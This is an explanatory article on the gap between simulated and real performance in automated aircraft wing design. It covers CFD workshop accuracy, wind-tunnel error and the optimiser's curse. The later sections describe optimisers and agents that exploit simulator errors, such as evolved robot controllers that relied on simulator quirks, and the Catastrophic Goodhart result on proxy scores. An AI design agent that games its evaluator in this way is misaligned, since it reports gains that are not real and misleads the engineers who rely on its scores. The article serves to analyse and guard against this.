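# The Sim-to-Real Gap in AI-Driven Engineering Design, and What Simulated Benchmarks Can Show About Self-Improvement

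## How an automated design system gets its feedback

Automated engineering design uses computer programs to search for a better wing, robot or other machine. The search program proposes a design, a simulator uses a mathematical model of the physics to compute how that design would behave, and the search program uses the resulting score to choose what to propose next. Numerical optimisers have worked this way for decades. Language-model systems called design agents now also propose designs, run simulations and revise their designs based on the results.

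The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what a simulator predicts for a design and what the built design does. No simulator matches the physical world exactly, so part of any improvement that a search finds in simulation may be missing from the finished machine. Aircraft wings illustrate this well because manufacturers have compared simulated wings with wind-tunnel and flight measurements for decades.

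### Once round the loop

Lift is the part of the air's force on a wing that acts at right angles to the oncoming flow and holds the aircraft up. Drag is the part that acts along the flow, and the engines have to overcome it. Stall is the loss of lift that occurs when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and the flow separates from its upper surface. Engineers express drag as a coefficient, which is the drag force divided by a reference area and by the dynamic pressure of the oncoming air. A drag count is a small unit, equal to a drag coefficient of 0.0001. For one half of an airliner at low speed with its flaps out, *HiLiftAeroML* (Ashton, Clark and colleagues, 2026) puts one count at 54.4 newtons, about the weight of a 5.5-kilogram object.

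*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests optimisers and AI agents on designing a wing for airliner speeds, using a computer simulation to score each design. A design is a list of 38 numbers. Twenty set the upper and lower profiles of the wing section, and the other 18 set the wing's outline and how its shape changes from root to tip. Software divides the air around the wing into a mesh of small cells, and a solver computes the flow through them by solving the equations of fluid flow numerically, a method called computational fluid dynamics (CFD). The solver adjusts the wing's angle of attack, its tilt to the oncoming air, until the computed lift is close to a target. It does this at three speeds between about 0.79 and 0.85 of the speed of sound, and the score is the geometric mean of the three lift-to-drag ratios.

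The system then revises its designs. CMA-ES, one of the conventional optimisers in the study, draws a batch of candidates at random and shifts the distribution it draws from towards those that scored well. The agents have more freedom and can inspect data on earlier wings, write analysis code, fit their own predictive models and call a numerical optimiser as a tool. Each run allows up to 4,096 quick predictions and 32 CFD evaluations, and at set points the system has to recommend one wing.

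Of the 6,629 CFD evaluations requested in the study, 4,009 returned no score. About two-thirds of those failed during meshing, before any flow calculation. Yang and colleagues caution that these failures reflect their software and do not show that a wing is physically impossible. In industry, people do much of the geometry and mesh preparation, but an automated loop has to manage without their help. Mani and Dorgan (2023), in *A Perspective on the State of Aerospace Computational Fluid Dynamics Technology*, write that cleaning up the geometry can take many hours, and that a surface mesh for a whole aircraft can take up to two weeks with one common type of mesh and a few hours with another.

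After a wing design passes simulation, engineers test a scale model of it in a wind tunnel, and then test the full-size wing in flight. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *Boeing 777X wind tunnel testing under way* (2013) described one such model, 4.22 metres long, with hundreds of embedded pressure sensors. The 777-9, a version of the same airliner, first flew in 2020, and Dexter (2026), in *Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году*, reported that its tests would run into 2027. Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* (2026) reported in November that certification was heading for another delay. Dexter blames the certification of the engines, so the length of this campaign is weak evidence of how long it takes to validate a wing. Engineers can use the measurements from the tunnel and from flight to correct both the simulator and the wing.

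### What each answer costs

An engineer can get feedback on a wing from five sources, which take from about a second to several years to produce a result.

| Source of feedback | Typical time per answer | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | About 1 second | One wing at three speeds (Yang and colleagues) |
| RANS simulation | About 2 hours | One wing at three speeds, on 16 processor cores (Yang and colleagues) |
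| RANS simulation | Up to 8 hours | A whole aircraft at a low angle of attack (Mani and Dorgan) |
| Scale-resolving simulation | About 11 hours | The median case for half an aircraft with flaps out, on 32 graphics processors (Ashton and colleagues) |
| Wind tunnel | Months | Design and construction of a model, and planning of the test (Mani and Dorgan) |
| Flight test | Years | The 777-9, an unusually slow case (Dexter) |

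A surrogate is a model that engineers train to predict the output of a slower simulator. Its predictions contain the simulator's errors as well as its own.

RANS (Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes) is the standard CFD method. Turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes. RANS solves for the average flow and approximates the effect of the eddies with formulas called a turbulence model, instead of computing each eddy. Engineers rely on RANS for cruise, where the air mostly stays attached to the wing. It is less reliable for take-off and landing, when the flaps and slats are out and the flow separates. Ashton and colleagues say this is why the industry still depends on wind tunnels for those conditions.

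Scale-resolving simulation is a more compute-intensive form of CFD that computes the larger turbulent motions directly and models only the small ones. It takes more computing time as a wing approaches stall, because the wake must be simulated for longer to get a reliable average. In Ashton and colleagues' dataset, the median case took 150 GPU-hours at an angle of attack of 4 degrees and 559 at 22 degrees. The most demanding case took 3,161 GPU-hours, or about four days on their 32 GPUs.

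A wind tunnel, by contrast, is slow to produce the first measurement of each new wing, and a design search keeps producing new wings. Mani and Dorgan point out that data come quickly once the model is in place and the air is moving. Measuring a fortieth angle of attack on the same wing therefore takes little extra time. Testing a single aircraft can also take a long time, since engineers step through many flap and slat settings. The low-speed tests of the 777X were planned to last about five months.

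Because of these prices, design teams use the cheap sources to choose which designs to test with the expensive ones. For example, Boeing (2003) said that the 767 programme had put more than 50 wing configurations through the wind tunnel, and that the 7E7, later renamed the 787, would probably need no more than a dozen. Boeing (2004) gave "as many as 60" for past aircraft, and slides from Boeing (2008) show a fall from 77 wings to 11. The starting figures disagree, perhaps because Boeing counted different things as a wing, but the drop is large in all of them. O'Reilly's textbook chapter, *Modeling Aerodynamic Flows in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, says that engineers once used the tunnel to screen many cruise-wing candidates and now use it to evaluate a few in detail. Mani and Dorgan still do not expect CFD to replace the tunnel in the foreseeable future.

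### Score, real performance and error

Write x for a design, s(x) for its simulated score and r(x) for the real performance of the built design on the same measure, with scores set so that higher is better. The simulator error is then

e(x) = s(x) − r(x).

A positive error means that the simulator overrates the design.

Even a wind tunnel test gives only an estimate of r(x), for reasons Mani and Dorgan list. Tunnels typically cannot reach the Reynolds number of full-scale flight (a measure of the air's inertia relative to its viscosity that increases with size and speed). The tunnel walls and the support holding the model also disturb the flow. Engineers often use CFD to compute corrections for these effects, so the tunnel result is not fully independent of the simulations it is used to check.

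In a search, what matters is the difference between two designs. For an old design a and a new design b,

s(b) − s(a) = [r(b) − r(a)] + [e(b) − e(a)].

The simulated gain is the real gain plus the change in the simulation's error. Suppose wing A has a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 in simulation and 18 in flight, and wing B has 21 in simulation and 18.4 in flight. The simulated gain is 1, but the real gain is only 0.4, because the error grew by 0.6, from 2 to 2.6. If the error had stayed at 2, the whole simulated gain would have been real, even though both simulated scores were too high.

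This is why engineers trust increments, the predicted differences between two designs or conditions, more than absolute values. The NPARC Alliance's *Overview of CFD Verification and Validation*, a guide from a NASA and US Air Force partnership on CFD software, gives the same equation and notes that part of the error cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other. More of it cancels when the two errors are alike, which is more plausible for two similar wings than for two very different ones.

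The error has two origins, and engineers check for them separately. Verification is the check that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation is the check that they are the right equations for the case. If m(x) is the score that an exact solution of the simulator's equations would give, then

e(x) = [s(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − r(x)].

Verification deals with the first bracket and requires no physical test. The NPARC Alliance's *Verification Assessment* defines it as checking that a program matches "the developer's conceptual description of the model" and the solution to that model. In an example from Mani and Dorgan, two NASA codes compute the friction of air on a flat plate, and their answers approach the same value as the mesh gets finer. This is good evidence that both codes implement the same turbulence model correctly, but not that the computed friction matches the friction on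 a real plate.

A simulator's validated domain is the range of designs and conditions in which someone has checked it against physical measurements. According to the NPARC Alliance's *Validation Assessment*, nobody can validate an entire CFD code, only its use for a range of applications with experimental data; use outside that range counts as "prediction". An optimiser that favours unusual shapes could produce designs outside the validated domain in an afternoon. Mani and Dorgan say that establishing such a domain generally takes several engineers several years.

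### The origin of the "reality gap"

The older name for the sim-to-real gap, "the reality gap", comes from evolutionary robotics, a field that breeds robot controllers by repeated mutation and selection. Its researchers needed simulators because thousands of trials on a real robot took too long, but they worried early on about relying on them. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots were nearly certain to fail on real ones.

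Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested that warning on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. They built a simulator from measurements of the robot's motors and sensors, evolved small neural networks in it to avoid obstacles or seek a light, and loaded the results onto the real robot. They set the random noise in the simulated sensors and motors at zero, at the measured level, or at double that level, and scored how closely real behaviour matched simulated behaviour, out of ten. For obstacle avoidance, the average scores were 6.2 with no noise, 8 with measured noise and 6.8 with double noise; for light seeking, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. These averages are rough, because the researchers scored by eye and each group had only five evolutionary runs.

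In two cases, selection found a strategy that worked only because of a specific error in the simulator. One controller, evolved in the noiseless simulator, turned exactly ninety degrees every time, which kept it circling the simulated arena indefinitely with a high score. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off the circuit and hit objects, because its network had never needed to detect objects on one side and was blind there. Too much noise in the simulator also caused a failure. One light-seeking controller relied on random jolts to push both of its sensors over a threshold together, and on the real robot, which was less noisy, it jittered from side to side and barely advanced.

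Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, use "reality gap" and "sim-to-real gap" interchangeably for any mismatch between a simulator's predictions and real observations. They attribute much of this gap to idealised assumptions that leave out factors such as friction, air resistance and sensor delay, and add that an AI system trained on such a simulator carries the gap into its behaviour.

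### The design, the designer and the simulator

A better score from an automated design system could reflect an improvement in the design, in the designer (the optimiser or agent that searches) or in the simulator. A simulated score is a different kind of evidence in each case. An AI system can work on all three. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, describe AI that supports or replaces parts of simulators, and simulators that train and evaluate AI. For a design system, self-improvement means changing its own code, tools, training or simulator in order to design better.

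A single design's score is a prediction about one physical object. The equation for gains applies directly, and a physical test of the old and new designs can show whether the gain is real.

One good wing may have been luck, so an automated designer has to be judged over many searches under the same rules. Yang and colleagues ran each method ten times on each task and graded the recommended wings without showing the grades to the optimiser. They note that even when all ten recommendations are valid, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of valid recommendations extends down to 69%. With enough runs, higher scores are direct evidence that a designer has become better at searching that simulator, but only indirect evidence about real wings, because a designer that became better at finding the simulator's errors would also score higher. Yang and colleagues say that their checks do not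 validate aerodynamic accuracy.

The score provides no evidence of the simulator's own accuracy. A revised simulator that gives every wing a higher score may be more or less accurate than the old one, and only a comparison with r(x) can show which. If a system changes its simulator and its designs in the same round, the scores before and after come from different simulators, so their difference measures neither change.

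Simulation is so much faster than physical testing that a design system will get nearly all of its feedback from s(x), whichever of these it is trying to improve. How much of that feedback does the sim-to-real gap remove? When can a simulated gain be accepted without a physical test?

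## How accurate aircraft simulators are

Aircraft simulators are much more accurate for normal cruise than for flight near stall or with the flaps out, where well-established CFD programs can disagree widely with one another and with measurements. A system searching for a better cruise wing therefore gets more reliable feedback than one searching for a better flap.

Much of the evidence comes from two series of public comparisons run through the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). The organisers publish a shape and a set of flight conditions, and teams compute the forces with their own programs. The organisers compare the results with each other and, where they can, with wind-tunnel data. The Drag Prediction Workshops cover cruise, and the High Lift Prediction Workshops cover take-off and landing, when slats extend from the front edge of the wing and flaps from the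 rear. Recent workshops in both series have used versions of the Common Research Model, a generic airliner whose shape is public.

### Sources of error

The first source of error is the turbulence model. AIAA's *Committee Summary* (2024) of the fifth High Lift Prediction Workshop cites "convincing evidence" that RANS models cannot reliably predict separated flow. This causes errors at the upper end of the cruise range as well as in landing and stall. In fast flight, the air over the top of the wing can exceed the speed of sound and then slow abruptly at a shock wave. When the wing has to lift more than its design value, the shock strengthens and the flow behind it can separate.

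The second source of error is transition. The boundary layer, the thin layer of slowed air next to the surface, is usually smooth, or laminar, near the front edge of the wing and becomes turbulent further back. A turbulent layer causes more friction but can follow a curved surface further before it separates. Where transition happens therefore affects both drag in cruise and the angle at which the wing stalls. Many simulations don't predict transition and instead treat the whole layer as turbulent.

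In the fifth High Lift workshop, many teams using a scale-resolving method underpredicted maximum lift. In several cases, treating the boundary layer on the slats as laminar brought the results much closer to the measurements. One calculation without this change, on a very fine mesh, appeared to converge to a lower lift than a coarser calculation that included it. A finer mesh reduces s(x) − m(x), the error in solving the equations, but it does not reduce the error from missing physics, which is part of m(x) − r(x). AIAA says it is still unclear whether the laminar treatment can be truly predictive.

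Transition may matter less in flight than in the wind tunnel. Specialists at a NASA workshop in May 2025 pointed out that the transition region is much smaller at the Reynolds numbers of full-size aircraft, so it might not significantly affect some of the quantities engineers need, according to *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025).

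Teams estimate mesh error, which comes from the finite size of the cells, by repeating a calculation on finer and finer meshes. In three dimensions the width of a cell is proportional to N^(−1/3), where N is the number of cells. In a second-order program the error falls with the square of the cell width, so the computed drag coefficient should follow

C_D(N) ≈ C_D(∞) + k N^(−2/3),

where k is a constant. A mesh with eight times as many cells has cells half as wide and a quarter of the error. If a team plots drag against N^(−2/3), the points should lie on a straight line, and extending the line to zero gives an estimate for an infinitely fine mesh.

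This works well in cruise. Tinoco and Keye report in *Drag Predictions at and beyond Cruise for the Common Research Model* that nearly all the results at the seventh Drag Prediction Workshop lay close to such a line across six meshes, the finest about forty times the size of the coarsest. In the landing configuration, RANS teams at the fifth High Lift workshop could not show that their answers settled as the mesh became finer, either at moderate angles of attack or at maximum lift.

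A simpler case at the same workshop indicates how much a team's choices matter. Teams computed the flow over a plain wing and fuselage at an angle of attack of 11 degrees, near maximum lift. Selected RANS results with the same turbulence model, adequate meshes and full convergence fell within 5 drag counts of each other. When AIAA included the other turbulence models and the less careful calculations, the range grew to 40 counts. There were no wind tunnel data for this case, so both ranges measure only how closely the programs agreed with each other.

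Simulations also leave out or simplify parts of the aircraft, such as the brackets that hold the slats. Omitting the brackets makes the calculation easier, but the simulated aircraft then differs from the real one. Coleman and colleagues report that many RANS programs can now solve their equations to machine precision near maximum lift on simplified shapes, such as one without these brackets. With the brackets in place, every RANS solution submitted for the full landing configuration at the fifth High Lift workshop had false patches of separation behind the brackets after stall. AIAA suspects that poor convergence explains more of these patches than people had thought.

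Wings also bend under load, but many simulations use the unloaded shape. *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model* (2026) compares CFD on a wing's nominal shape with pressures measured on a flexible wind-tunnel model. In earlier measurements on the Common Research Model, the wing tip rose about 25 millimetres and twisted nose-down about half a degree at the cruise point. That twist reduces lift on the outer wing and can move the shock forward or remove it. In the 2026 comparison, the mismatch between CFD and measurement grew from root to tip, as the twist did.

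Bending is roughly proportional to the dynamic pressure multiplied by the lift coefficient (the lift force scaled in the same way as the drag coefficient), so it matters most in fast, heavily loaded flight. Engineers can put the measured shape of an existing wing into the simulator, but a newly proposed wing has no measured shape, so the design system must also compute the bending by coupling the flow solver to a structural model. Only two organisations tried this at the seventh Drag Prediction Workshop. Their results agreed well on twist and less well on bending, and Tinoco and Keye considered two sets of results too few for firm conclusions.

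Flutter, a vibration in which the airflow feeds energy into a flexible wing, is even harder to predict. AIAA's *DPW-8 & AePW-4 Workshop Update* (2024) describes a very large spread in flutter predictions at two earlier workshops, which used conditions with massive flow separation.

Surface roughness can trigger an earlier transition to turbulence and add friction. Participants at NASA's 2025 workshop said that its effect was still very uncertain, both during transition and once the boundary layer was turbulent. Manufacturing also adds small steps, gaps and waves that the computer model lacks, which should matter most for wings that rely on long stretches of laminar flow. The fifth High Lift workshop does little to measure manufacturing error, because its Reynolds-number test used the tunnel model's shape as designed and its build-up test did not require participants to use the shape of a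 specific tunnel model.

### Cruise: the seventh Drag Prediction Workshop

For the seventh workshop, in June 2022, 18 teams submitted 33 sets of results. In the main comparison, they simulated the wing and fuselage at 85% of the speed of sound and raised the angle of attack from 2.75 to 4.25 degrees in quarter-degree steps. This took the wing from near its design lift coefficient of 0.50 into separated flow.

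The teams had access to the measurements, so the comparison was not blind. NASA had first tested the model in 2010, and the organisers supplied the measured bent shape of the wing at each angle, which removed one of the errors a designer would face with a new wing.

Tinoco and Keye shifted every curve to pass through the same measured point, at a lift coefficient of 0.53. They added one constant to each program's angle of attack and another to its pitching moment, the turning effect that pushes the aircraft's nose up or down. After the shift, the solutions were essentially identical up to a lift coefficient of about 0.57. Above that, airflow separation behind the shock increased and the solutions spread apart. At an angle of attack of 4.25 degrees, they differed by 0.05 in lift coefficient, a tenth of the design value, and by 0.043 in pitching moment. In AIAA's later update, the agreement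 extends to a lift coefficient of about 0.61.

The shift removes any constant offset in each program's angle of attack or pitching moment, so the agreement is only in trends. Before the shift, the programs shared an error. They computed too much lift near the rear edge of the outer wing, which made the pitching moment too strongly nose-down. This excess changed little as the angle of attack increased. Tinoco and Keye ruled out the geometry as its cause and had no other explanation.

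Agreement among the 33 submissions is also weaker evidence than agreement among 33 independent results would be. At least 23 of them used versions of one turbulence model, Spalart–Allmaras, and programs with the same model can share its errors. A few solutions matched the measurements very well at high angles, but Tinoco and Keye could not say why, so an engineer cannot tell in advance which program to trust on a new wing.

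AIAA then set up a working group to look for the cause of the spread. The possible causes it considered included differences between families of turbulence model, the mesh's effect on the shock's position, and the possibility that RANS cannot capture the first stage of separation at all. AIAA's *DPW-8 & AePW-4 All-Hands Meeting and Mini Workshop 1* (2025) describes the group's approach of starting with a two-dimensional wing section to isolate causes before returning to the full wing.

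AIAA scheduled the eighth workshop for 6 and 7 June 2026 and promised a report afterwards. Chwalowski (2026), in *AePW-4 High-Angle Working Group Meeting*, said the organisers planned to present the key findings at AIAA's SciTech conference in January 2027. Until then, the 2022 workshop is the best guide to how closely cruise predictions agree.

### Take-off and landing: the High Lift workshops

Maximum lift determines how slowly an aircraft can safely fly, and so its minimum take-off and landing speeds. At the fifth High Lift Prediction Workshop, in August 2024, teams simulated airflow around a series of shapes, each with more parts than the last, to find which part was hardest to simulate. They used RANS and two kinds of scale-resolving simulation. Wall-modelled large-eddy simulation (LES) computes the large eddies and approximates the flow closest to the surface. Hybrid methods use RANS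 near the surface and resolve eddies further away.

AIAA measured disagreement as 2√3 times the standard deviation of the results. If the results were evenly spread, this would equal the width of their range.

| Angle of attack | Parts added to wing and fuselage | RANS | Hybrid | Wall-modelled LES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Slats | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Low | Slats and flaps | 0.077 | 0.087 | 0.148 |
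| Low | Slats, flaps and engine housing | 0.097 | 0.255 | 0.167 |
| Near maximum lift | Slats | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Near maximum lift | Slats and flaps | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Near maximum lift | Slats, flaps and engine housing | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

*Scatter in computed lift coefficient at the fifth High Lift workshop (AIAA).*

Near maximum lift, the RANS results are far more scattered than those from the other methods. At low angles with the flaps out, RANS is no worse than the scale-resolving methods, because the load on the flaps is highest at those angles and is hard to compute with any of the methods. In about half of the wall-modelled LES teams' results, the flow stayed attached to the flaps much better than it did in the wind tunnel.

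A simulator that works on one aircraft shape may do worse on a simpler one. Adding the slats improved agreement with the wind tunnel, and the plain wing without them was one of the harder cases to simulate. Adding the engine housing also generally improved agreement compared with slats and flaps alone.

The scatter has persisted over the last three workshops. AIAA also found no obvious improvement since the fourth workshop in how closely results for the full landing configuration matched wind-tunnel data. One possible reason is that more teams submitted results from a wider range of programs. After stall, all the solutions from the newer, scale-resolving methods had more realistic flow patterns than the RANS solutions. This matters because a method that predicts a loss of lift for the right physical reason is more likely to work on another wing.

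NASA had set a target for these methods of computing maximum lift to within 5%, with the same accuracy as the flight tests used for certification. For an aircraft with a maximum lift coefficient of 2.4, that allows an error of 0.12 either way, or a band 0.24 wide. The scatter of 0.19 for the two scale-resolving methods would fit within that band, but the RANS scatter of 0.47 would not. Scatter does not measure accuracy, however, because closely grouped results can all be too high or too low.

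Participants at NASA's 2025 workshop agreed that wall-modelled LES had made significant progress towards the target. But they said nobody had yet used it to show "a true predictive capability" on a representative high-lift shape the field had not already used for validation. Teams had worked on the Common Research Model for years and knew which meshes and settings suited it. They had also compared notes in the year before the High Lift workshop, which sped up learning but made their results less independent and not truly blind.

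The familiar high-lift model may also be an easy case. Some participants noted that pressure largely drives the flow over it at low speed, which makes the flow much easier to predict than flows where friction matters more. Even the flow over a smooth bump on a flat surface, in the standard Boeing speed bump test, was harder to predict. They also said that wall-modelled LES often did worse than RANS at low angles of attack and still needed expert users. These are the opinions of specialists, many of whom work on the methods, so their caution about untested shapes is good evidence. That caution applies to automated search, which produces such shapes all the time.

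### Why differences are easier to predict

How much better a simulator predicts an increment than an absolute value depends on how closely the errors of the two designs are related. Let σ be the standard deviation of the simulator error, assumed to be the same for designs a and b, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The variance of the error in the difference is

Var[e(b) − e(a)] = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ),

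and its standard deviation is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). A constant bias does not appear in the formula because it cancels completely.

Suppose that a simulator predicts 5 counts less drag for a new wing than for the old one, and that σ is 4 counts. If the new wing is a small change to the old one, ρ might be 0.9. The standard deviation of the error in the gain is then 4 × √0.2, or 1.8 counts, and the gain is nearly three times that. If the new wing has a very different shape, ρ might be 0.3. The standard deviation is then 4 × √1.4, or 4.7 counts, which is about as large as the gain.

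If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the chance that the new wing really has less drag is about 99.7% in the first case and 85% in the second. These figures assume that the new wing was not chosen for its score, but an optimiser does choose designs by their scores. When ρ is 0.5, the error in the difference is as large as the error in a single prediction, and when ρ is lower, it is larger.

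The workshops provide some direct evidence that increments are more reliable. At the seventh Drag Prediction Workshop, teams computed how drag changed with Reynolds number and dynamic pressure at the design lift. Their trends were consistent with the measurements and depended little on the turbulence model. The excess lift near the rear edge of the wing was nearly the same at every angle, so this error mostly cancels in increments.

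NASA engineers found a similar result for a truss-braced wing. Their simulations matched the trends in lift and drag measured in the wind tunnel, though the whole lift curve was shifted in angle of attack. The simulations would therefore give the wrong lift at a given angle, but roughly the right change in lift between two angles wherever the curve is close to straight.

The evidence is weaker with the flaps out. At the fifth High Lift workshop, teams computed the landing configuration at Reynolds numbers from about 1 million to 30 million. Their absolute values disagreed too much for AIAA to draw any useful conclusion about lift. The trends within each team's results were more consistent and mostly resembled the tunnel trends, but the tunnel data were preliminary, and AIAA warned that better measurements might not show the same agreement. It also suggested that increments should be accurate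 to perhaps 0.005 to 0.01 in lift coefficient, far smaller than the scatter in the table.

Most of these increments are changes in flight condition for one fixed shape. A design search needs the difference between two shapes, and the simulator's errors for two shapes may be less alike. Some earlier Drag Prediction Workshops compared an aircraft with and without an engine housing or a fairing, but these were additions to the same wing. The correlation between the errors is also likely to fall if the flow stays attached on one design and separates on the other. To estimate ρ for a particular search, engineers would need to physically test several designs like the ones it produces.

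### The wind tunnel's own gap

Engineers usually measure simulator error against a wind-tunnel result, w(x), and not against r(x) itself. The difference they see is

s(x) − w(x) = e(x) − [w(x) − r(x)].

A simulator could match wind-tunnel measurements perfectly and still be wrong about flight if both have the same error. A disagreement between the two could also come from an error in the tunnel measurements.

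Scale is one cause of wind tunnel error. *NASA High Lift Common Research Model (CRM-HL) Wind Tunnel Tests* (Winski, 2025) describes tests of a 5.2% scale model in NASA's National Transonic Facility. The tunnel can run very cold, which makes the gas denser and less viscous and brings the small model's Reynolds number closer to that of flight. In the conditions for the seventh Drag Prediction Workshop, cooling the gas from 100 to −250 degrees Fahrenheit (38 to −157 degrees Celsius) raised the Reynolds number from 5 million to 20 million at the same dynamic pressure.

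To reach a Reynolds number of 30 million, the test also used a higher dynamic pressure, 1,980 pounds per square foot instead of 1,310, which bends the model's wing more. An engineer could mistake the effect of this bending for an effect of Reynolds number, so the organisers included a fourth condition, with a Reynolds number of 20 million at the higher pressure. Comparing it with the 20-million case at the lower pressure isolates the effect of bending, and comparing it with the 30-million case isolates the effect of Reynolds number.

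Many simulations place the aircraft in free air, without the wind tunnel's walls or mounting, and engineers correct the tunnel data to match. Participants at NASA's 2025 workshop recommended including the tunnel's geometry and the aircraft model's deformation when checking a simulator. They added that this was harder than a free-air calculation, and that CFD groups did not all set the flow conditions the same way, or the way the tunnel does. AIAA's working group on test environments planned to simulate the Common Research Model alone, then with its supporting strut and sting (the rod that holds it), then with the larger support behind them, and later with the tunnel walls. The group also asked how much of the spread between computation and experiment came from the test environment.

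Comparisons between tunnels show roughly how large these errors are. When NASA tested the Common Research Model in two of its tunnels, lift and pitching moment agreed closely, but drag differed by up to nearly 10 counts, possibly because the supports were different. In high-lift tests, AIAA expects lift coefficients from different tunnels to repeat to within about 0.01, which is small compared with the scatter between simulations near maximum lift. In cruise, a difference of several drag counts between tunnels would be as large as many of the gains designers look for.

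Engineers can still measure a gain of 5 counts if they test both wings in the same tunnel on the same mounting, because much of the tunnel's error cancels. Tinoco and Keye say that tunnels, like CFD, predict differences better than absolute values.

### The Gulfstream G650 accident

Absolute values matter most for safety limits. A crew needs to know the angle at which their aircraft will stall, and knowing how much it differs from another aircraft's stall angle helps little if the figure for the other aircraft is wrong. On 2 April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed at Roswell, New Mexico, during a flight test of take-off with one engine inoperative. Its right wing stalled just after lift-off, the aircraft rolled, and all four people on board died.

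The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that Gulfstream's estimate of the stall angle in ground effect was too high, so the crew appeared to have a safety margin that did not exist. Ground effect is the change in airflow when a wing is close to the runway. It increases lift at a given angle of attack, but it can also make the wing stall at a lower angle than in open air. The NTSB also blamed take-off speeds that Gulfstream had set too low and the test team's increasingly aggressive attempts to achieve them.

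The accident involved a condition in which stall is hard to predict, and it happened after physical testing had begun, though it is not a measurement of any particular CFD program's error. Earlier G650 test flights had included uncommanded rolls. According to the NTSB, these were signs that the estimated stall angle was too high, and Gulfstream had not investigated them adequately.

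## How optimisers exploit simulator error

The prediction workshops measured simulator error on aircraft shapes that people had picked beforehand. A search program instead picks shapes by their scores, which changes how much error to expect. A design can score well because it is good or because simulator error raises its score, and choosing the highest score favours both. The winning design's score therefore tends to be too high, even if the simulator is right on average across all the candidates.

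### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and analysed it for decisions in general. In its simplest example, an analyst chooses among three options that are all worth exactly zero. The analyst has an unbiased estimate of each, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of one. If the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate is 0.85 on average, although the option is worth zero. With 30 such options, the average disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to textbook figures in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

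Disappointment shrinks only slowly as the options' true values move apart. When the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 standard deviations on average. Smith and Winkler's original paper gave 0.22 for this case. A faulty simulation had made the paper's figures too low, and they published a correction in 2007.

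In a design search, suppose that the real merit r of the candidates follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σr. Suppose that the simulator error e is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σe, and is independent of r. The score is s = r + e, so its variance is σr² + σe². Its covariance with r is σr², because e is independent of r. For normal variables, the expected value of r rises in a straight line with s, and the slope is the covariance divided by the variance of s:

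E[r | s] − μ = (s − μ) × σr² / (σr² + σe²).

The fraction is the share of the apparent gain over the average candidate that is expected to be real. A bias that is the same for every candidate cancels out, so σe measures only how much the error varies between candidates.

With 1,000 independent candidates and σr and σe both equal to 2 drag counts, the standard deviation of the scores is √8, or 2.83 counts. The best of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the apparent gain is about 9.2 counts. Half of that, about 4.6 counts, is real. With a perfect simulator, the search would have found a real gain of 3.24 × 2, or 6.5 counts. The error therefore inflates the reported gain and reduces the real gain by about 1.9 counts.

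The real share of the apparent gain can fall late in a search, when the remaining candidates are nearly equally good. If σr drops to 0.5 counts while σe stays at 2, only 6% of the apparent gain is real. In practice σe often drops too, because similar designs have similar errors, so whether the real share falls depends on which spread shrinks faster.

The curse does not require normal distributions. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define a "simulation optimization bias" for robot controllers: the expected score of the controller that does best in simulation, minus the expected performance of the truly best controller. They prove that this bias is never negative, even if the errors in the simulator's physical parameters are unbiased. Whatever the errors are, the highest simulated score is at least as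 high as the truly best controller's simulated score, so the same holds on average.

An experiment with robot swarms comes close to isolating the effect of selection. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (2021), Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues evolved neural networks to control 20 small robots on five missions, and also tested an unoptimised random walk. The evolved networks did much better than the random walk in simulation, but only marginally better on real robots. The random walk performed about the same in both settings, so the simulator was misleading only for the optimised behaviours. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because a random walk may also depend less on details that the simulator got wrong, such as friction between robots.

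### When more search adds nothing real

With independent normal errors, more search still helps. Searching a million candidates in the earlier example would give an apparent gain of 13.8 counts and a real gain of 6.9. But a simulator can also fail badly on a few designs, because of a bug or a calculation that has not converged.

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds a random bonus of between 50 and several hundred counts, and that these candidates are otherwise typical. A search over 100 candidates will probably miss the bug, and its expected real gain is about 3.2 counts. A search over 1,000 will probably hit it, which lowers the expected real gain to about 1.7 counts. With 10,000 candidates, the expected real gain is close to zero because the winner is almost certainly a typical design with a large bonus.

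Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. Their subject is the training of language models, but the theorem applies to any score that is the sum of real value and error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An error has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error has a tail of this kind, is independent of real merit and has a sufficiently heavier tail than real merit does, then

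E[r | s ≥ t] → E[r] as t → ∞.

As the score threshold for accepting a design rises, the accepted designs become no better than average. When a heavy-tailed error and a light-tailed merit add up to an extreme score, the most likely cause is an extreme error, which provides no information about merit.

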